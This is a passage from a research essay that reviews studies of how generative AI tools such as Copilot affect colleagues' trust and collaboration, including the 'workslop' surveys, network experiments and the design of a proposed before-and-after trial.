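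The workers answered as many threads as before and at about the same speed, so they don't seem to have withdrawn from their colleagues. But the researchers couldn't see what anyone wrote, so they couldn't tell how the workers had cut their time in Outlook. A worker could save an hour by having Copilot draft her replies, by reading its summary of a thread instead of her colleagues' messages, or by using it to find the few emails that need an answer. These uses have very different implications for trust, and colleagues would have little reason to resent the last one.

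The shared documents took about three days less to complete. They should have taken longer if people had begun to distrust and recheck one another's drafts. But less careful checking would also have saved time, and the result comes from fewer than 2,000 workers.

Time in meetings didn't change on average, though *Early Impacts of M365 Copilot* (2025), an earlier report on 56 of the firms, found significant decreases in about as many firms as significant increases. Workers with a licence were also half a percentage point more likely to arrive late to meetings or leave early, from a base of 31%. They may have been relying on the AI's summary to tell them what they missed, and their colleagues might well mind, but the study didn't cover either possibility.

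The typical worker had only one close coworker with a licence, so the experiment can't show what happens when a whole team uses AI. It also didn't measure how the tool affected recipients. It would be useful to know how quickly colleagues answered the AI users' emails, or how often they had to write back to ask what an email meant. If a worker saves ten minutes on a report but her colleague spends fifteen working out what it says, the experiment counts the time saved but probably not the time lost. Three of the four researchers work for Microsoft, which sells Copilot.

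### Workslop

Choudhuri, Meijer and colleagues (2026) point out in *What Makes a Great Co-Worker in an AI-Native Workplace?* that collaboration software has long been able to save one person time by creating work for another. In September 2025, Kate Niederhoffer and colleagues named the AI version of this problem "workslop" in the Harvard Business Review. Workslop is AI-generated work that looks finished but lacks the substance to be useful, so the recipient has to interpret, correct or redo it. The researchers came from BetterUp, which sells workplace coaching, and from the Stanford laboratory led by Jeff Hancock, who had helped to define AI-mediated communication five years earlier.

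BetterUp's *The hidden cost of AI “workslop”* reports an online survey of 1,150 full-time American desk workers in August and September 2025, though BetterUp's account gives the sample as 1,004 in one place. Of those surveyed, 40% had received workslop in the previous month, and 53% admitted that some of the work they sent might be workslop. Recipients spent an average of 1 hour and 51 minutes dealing with each case. About half thought the sender less creative, capable and reliable as a result, and nearly a third were less willing to work with that person again.

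The most quoted figure is that 42% of recipients said they saw the sender as less trustworthy, which is different from a 42% fall in trust. Collins (2025), in *Is there an AI workslop problem?*, reports that about 10% said they thought more highly of the sender, and suspects that some people weren't answering carefully. That leaves about 48%, the largest group, whose trust didn't change.

The survey didn't measure how far trust fell. If everyone whose opinion changed had moved by one point on a seven-point scale, from a starting average of 5, recipients' average trust would have fallen by 0.32 points (0.42 − 0.10), or about 6%. Only 40% of workers had received any workslop, so about 17% of the whole sample (0.40 × 0.42) trusted a colleague less because of it.

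BetterUp estimates that workslop costs $186 a month per employee, or over $9 million a year for a firm of 10,000 people. These figures agree only if the $186 applies to the 40% who received workslop, since applying it to all 10,000 people would give about $22 million a year. BetterUp also says that each case took about 20 minutes longer than if the sender had done the work personally. Counting only those extra 20 minutes, instead of the full 1 hour and 51 minutes, reduces the $9 million to about $1.6 million.

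Collins objects that the survey had no proper comparison. Workers also send each other bad reports without AI, and someone who sends careless AI work might have sent careless work anyway. The survey also covered only the bad AI work people had received, not the good, so it can't show whether AI helped or harmed them overall.

The wording of the question may also have inflated the loss of trust. According to Axios' *AI "workslop" sabotages productivity, study finds* (2025), the researchers described workslop to participants without using the word, which could have biased their answers. But the description included work that "seems like the sender didn't put in enough effort". Participants who had such a case in mind had already judged the sender careless before they rated that person's reliability. Participants also had to guess whether AI had written the work, and its poor quality may have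 made them suspect AI, as may have happened at Zapier.

All the respondents answered from memory, and people probably remember a report that took up an afternoon better than five that each needed two minutes' tidying. Nobody had recorded beforehand how much they trusted the sender. Self-selection could make later figures less reliable, since BetterUp's *Workslop is the new busywork. And it’s costing millions* invites readers to share their own workslop stories, and people with a grievance are more likely to accept. The company presents its findings beside advertisements for a platform that it says will fix the problem. This gives BetterUp a reason to prefer the largest estimate, though it doesn't make the survey wrong.

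A preprint, *Workslop*, reports that 38% of 962 desk workers had received workslop, that dealing with it took 3.4 hours a month, and that it made them see the sender as less trustworthy. These figures are so close to the first set that they may come from the same survey, so they shouldn't count as independent confirmation. The preprint also reports that sending workslop was more common among people who trusted AI highly, had little say over how they used it, worked for organisations that encouraged its use, or felt unsafe admitting mistakes and asking questions at work.

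The last of these suggests that low trust may cause workslop as well as result from it, though a survey taken once can't show which came first. An employee who is stuck and afraid to say so has a good reason to send her boss something polished. Hancock told MacLellan (2025), in *AI promised to revolutionize productivity. Instead, ‘workslop’ is a giant time suck*, that teams whose members critique each other's work have less workslop.

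Workslop doesn't always mean that the sender was lazy. In *AI Workslop*, de Fine Licht (2026) compares it with shirking but questions whether a bad result shows that someone withheld effort. A junior analyst might spend all day with a chatbot on a forecast she doesn't know how to make. Because her manager sees only the forecast, he can't tell that she lacked ability rather than goodwill.

### Who has to explain a bad report

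Many senders may never have to explain themselves. According to The Decoder, 34% of recipients reported an incident. Some of the others may have spoken to the sender directly, but if a recipient quietly fixed the work, the sender had nothing to explain. In those cases, the recipient learns not to rely on the sender, who believes the work was fine.

Careless use of AI is common. The University of Melbourne's *AI ‘workslop’ is creating unnecessary extra work* reports that 66% of employees who use AI at work have relied on its output without evaluating it. It also describes a A$440,000 report by the consultancy Deloitte Australia that contained AI errors. A client who has paid that much can demand an explanation, but a colleague who receives a faulty spreadsheet late in the day may find it easier to fix the errors than to ask about them.

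Choudhuri and colleagues interviewed 22 Microsoft employees and surveyed 1,534, then listed the obligations they expect colleagues to meet when preparing, sharing and taking responsibility for AI-supported work. Respondents disagreed about whether an AI should itself be responsible for the outcome of its work. Teams elsewhere can't assume that everyone knows who answers for a chatbot's figures if staff at a company that builds these tools don't agree. The survey covers one company at one time, so it can't show whether AI has changed what colleagues expect.

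### Whether colleagues still turn to people who use AI

People who distrust a colleague are probably less likely to ask her for help. *GenAI adoption increases the density of knowledge and collaboration networks* (Büchsenschuss, Koch-Bayram and colleagues, 2026) describes a three-month experiment with 316 employees in 42 teams at a European technology services firm. The researchers randomly assigned some employees to use an AI assistant that drew on the firm's own knowledge, while others worked as usual.

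The AI users became more central in the firm's networks. They had more connections and exchanged knowledge more often than employees without the tool. Specialists gained the most as sources of knowledge. These results are hard to reconcile with the idea that people generally avoid colleagues who use AI, or with the earlier finding that coworkers help such colleagues less.

However, people can become more central without being trusted more. If only one person in a group can search ten years of project files in seconds, the others will ask her to do it whether or not they trust her. Some of her new popularity may come from the tool and could disappear once everyone has it. The researchers also suggest that AI frees time for collaboration, which would let her talk to more people without any of them trusting her more.

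AI could also reduce how much colleagues need each other. In *The Cybernetic Teammate*, Dell'Acqua, Ayoubi and colleagues (2025) describe an experiment in which 791 professionals at the consumer goods company Procter & Gamble developed product ideas alone or in pairs, with or without AI. Individuals with AI did as well as pairs without it. The AI users also reported more positive emotions, but this doesn't show how they felt about their colleagues. If firms respond by having people work alone more often, coworkers will have fewer chances to find out whether they can rely on each other, a loss that ratings of individual messages wouldn't measure.

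### The missing before-and-after study

No completed field experiment or panel study seems to have measured trust between colleagues before and after they adopted generative AI, although one may exist unpublished. The closest study, *Generative AI and the Social Fabric of Organizations* (Castro, 2026), is a registered trial in progress at 80 branches of a commercial bank in Uganda, planned to run from September 2026 to December 2027. The researchers have matched the branches in 40 pairs, and loan officers at one randomly chosen branch in each pair get an AI tool to help with their analysis. The main outcome is how staff support each other and exchange knowledge with peers and supervisors. That is close to trust, but a loan officer might consult her supervisor less either because she trusts him less or because the tool has already answered her question.

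To tell these apart, researchers would have to ask people about particular colleagues. Before the firm introduces the tool, each employee could rate three colleagues on ability, goodwill and integrity, and say whether she would admit a mistake to them. Every few months afterwards, she would answer the same questions and estimate how often each colleague used AI. With logs of actual use, the researchers could then separate the effects of actual and suspected use among people who have known each other for years. Hohenstein and colleagues tried to separate these effects in seven-minute conversations.

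The study would also need to record what people do. *Generative AI and the Restructuring of Workplace Collaboration*, another registered trial, plans to log how often workers consult peers and supervisors, what they ask about, and whether they do so before or after writing their own draft. Someone who asks for advice beforehand is admitting that she doesn't know the answer, which takes more trust than asking for comments on a finished draft. To cover accountability, the researchers could also record errors in AI-assisted messages, who noticed them, and whether anyone asked the sender to explain.

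Even a large trial could miss a real loss of trust. Suppose the 80 branches in Uganda have 10 staff each, and colleagues in the same branch answer somewhat alike (a correlation of 0.1). The 800 staff would then provide about as much information as 420 unrelated people, and the trial would have an 80% chance of detecting a change of 0.27 standard deviations. Schilke and Reimann found a drop of 0.46 when readers learned that a director had used ChatGPT. But if only 36% of staff become regular users, as the Copilot figures suggest, and trust falls only in them, the average drop would be about 0.17 (0.36 × 0.46), which is less than the trial could reliably detect.

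Asking everyone about trust beforehand would help, because people who trusted a colleague in August will mostly still trust her in December, and the researchers can subtract that stable part. If the earlier and later answers correlate at 0.7, the smallest change the trial could reliably detect falls from 0.27 to about 0.2. That is still slightly too large, so the researchers would need more branches or would need to focus on what staff think of colleagues they know use AI.
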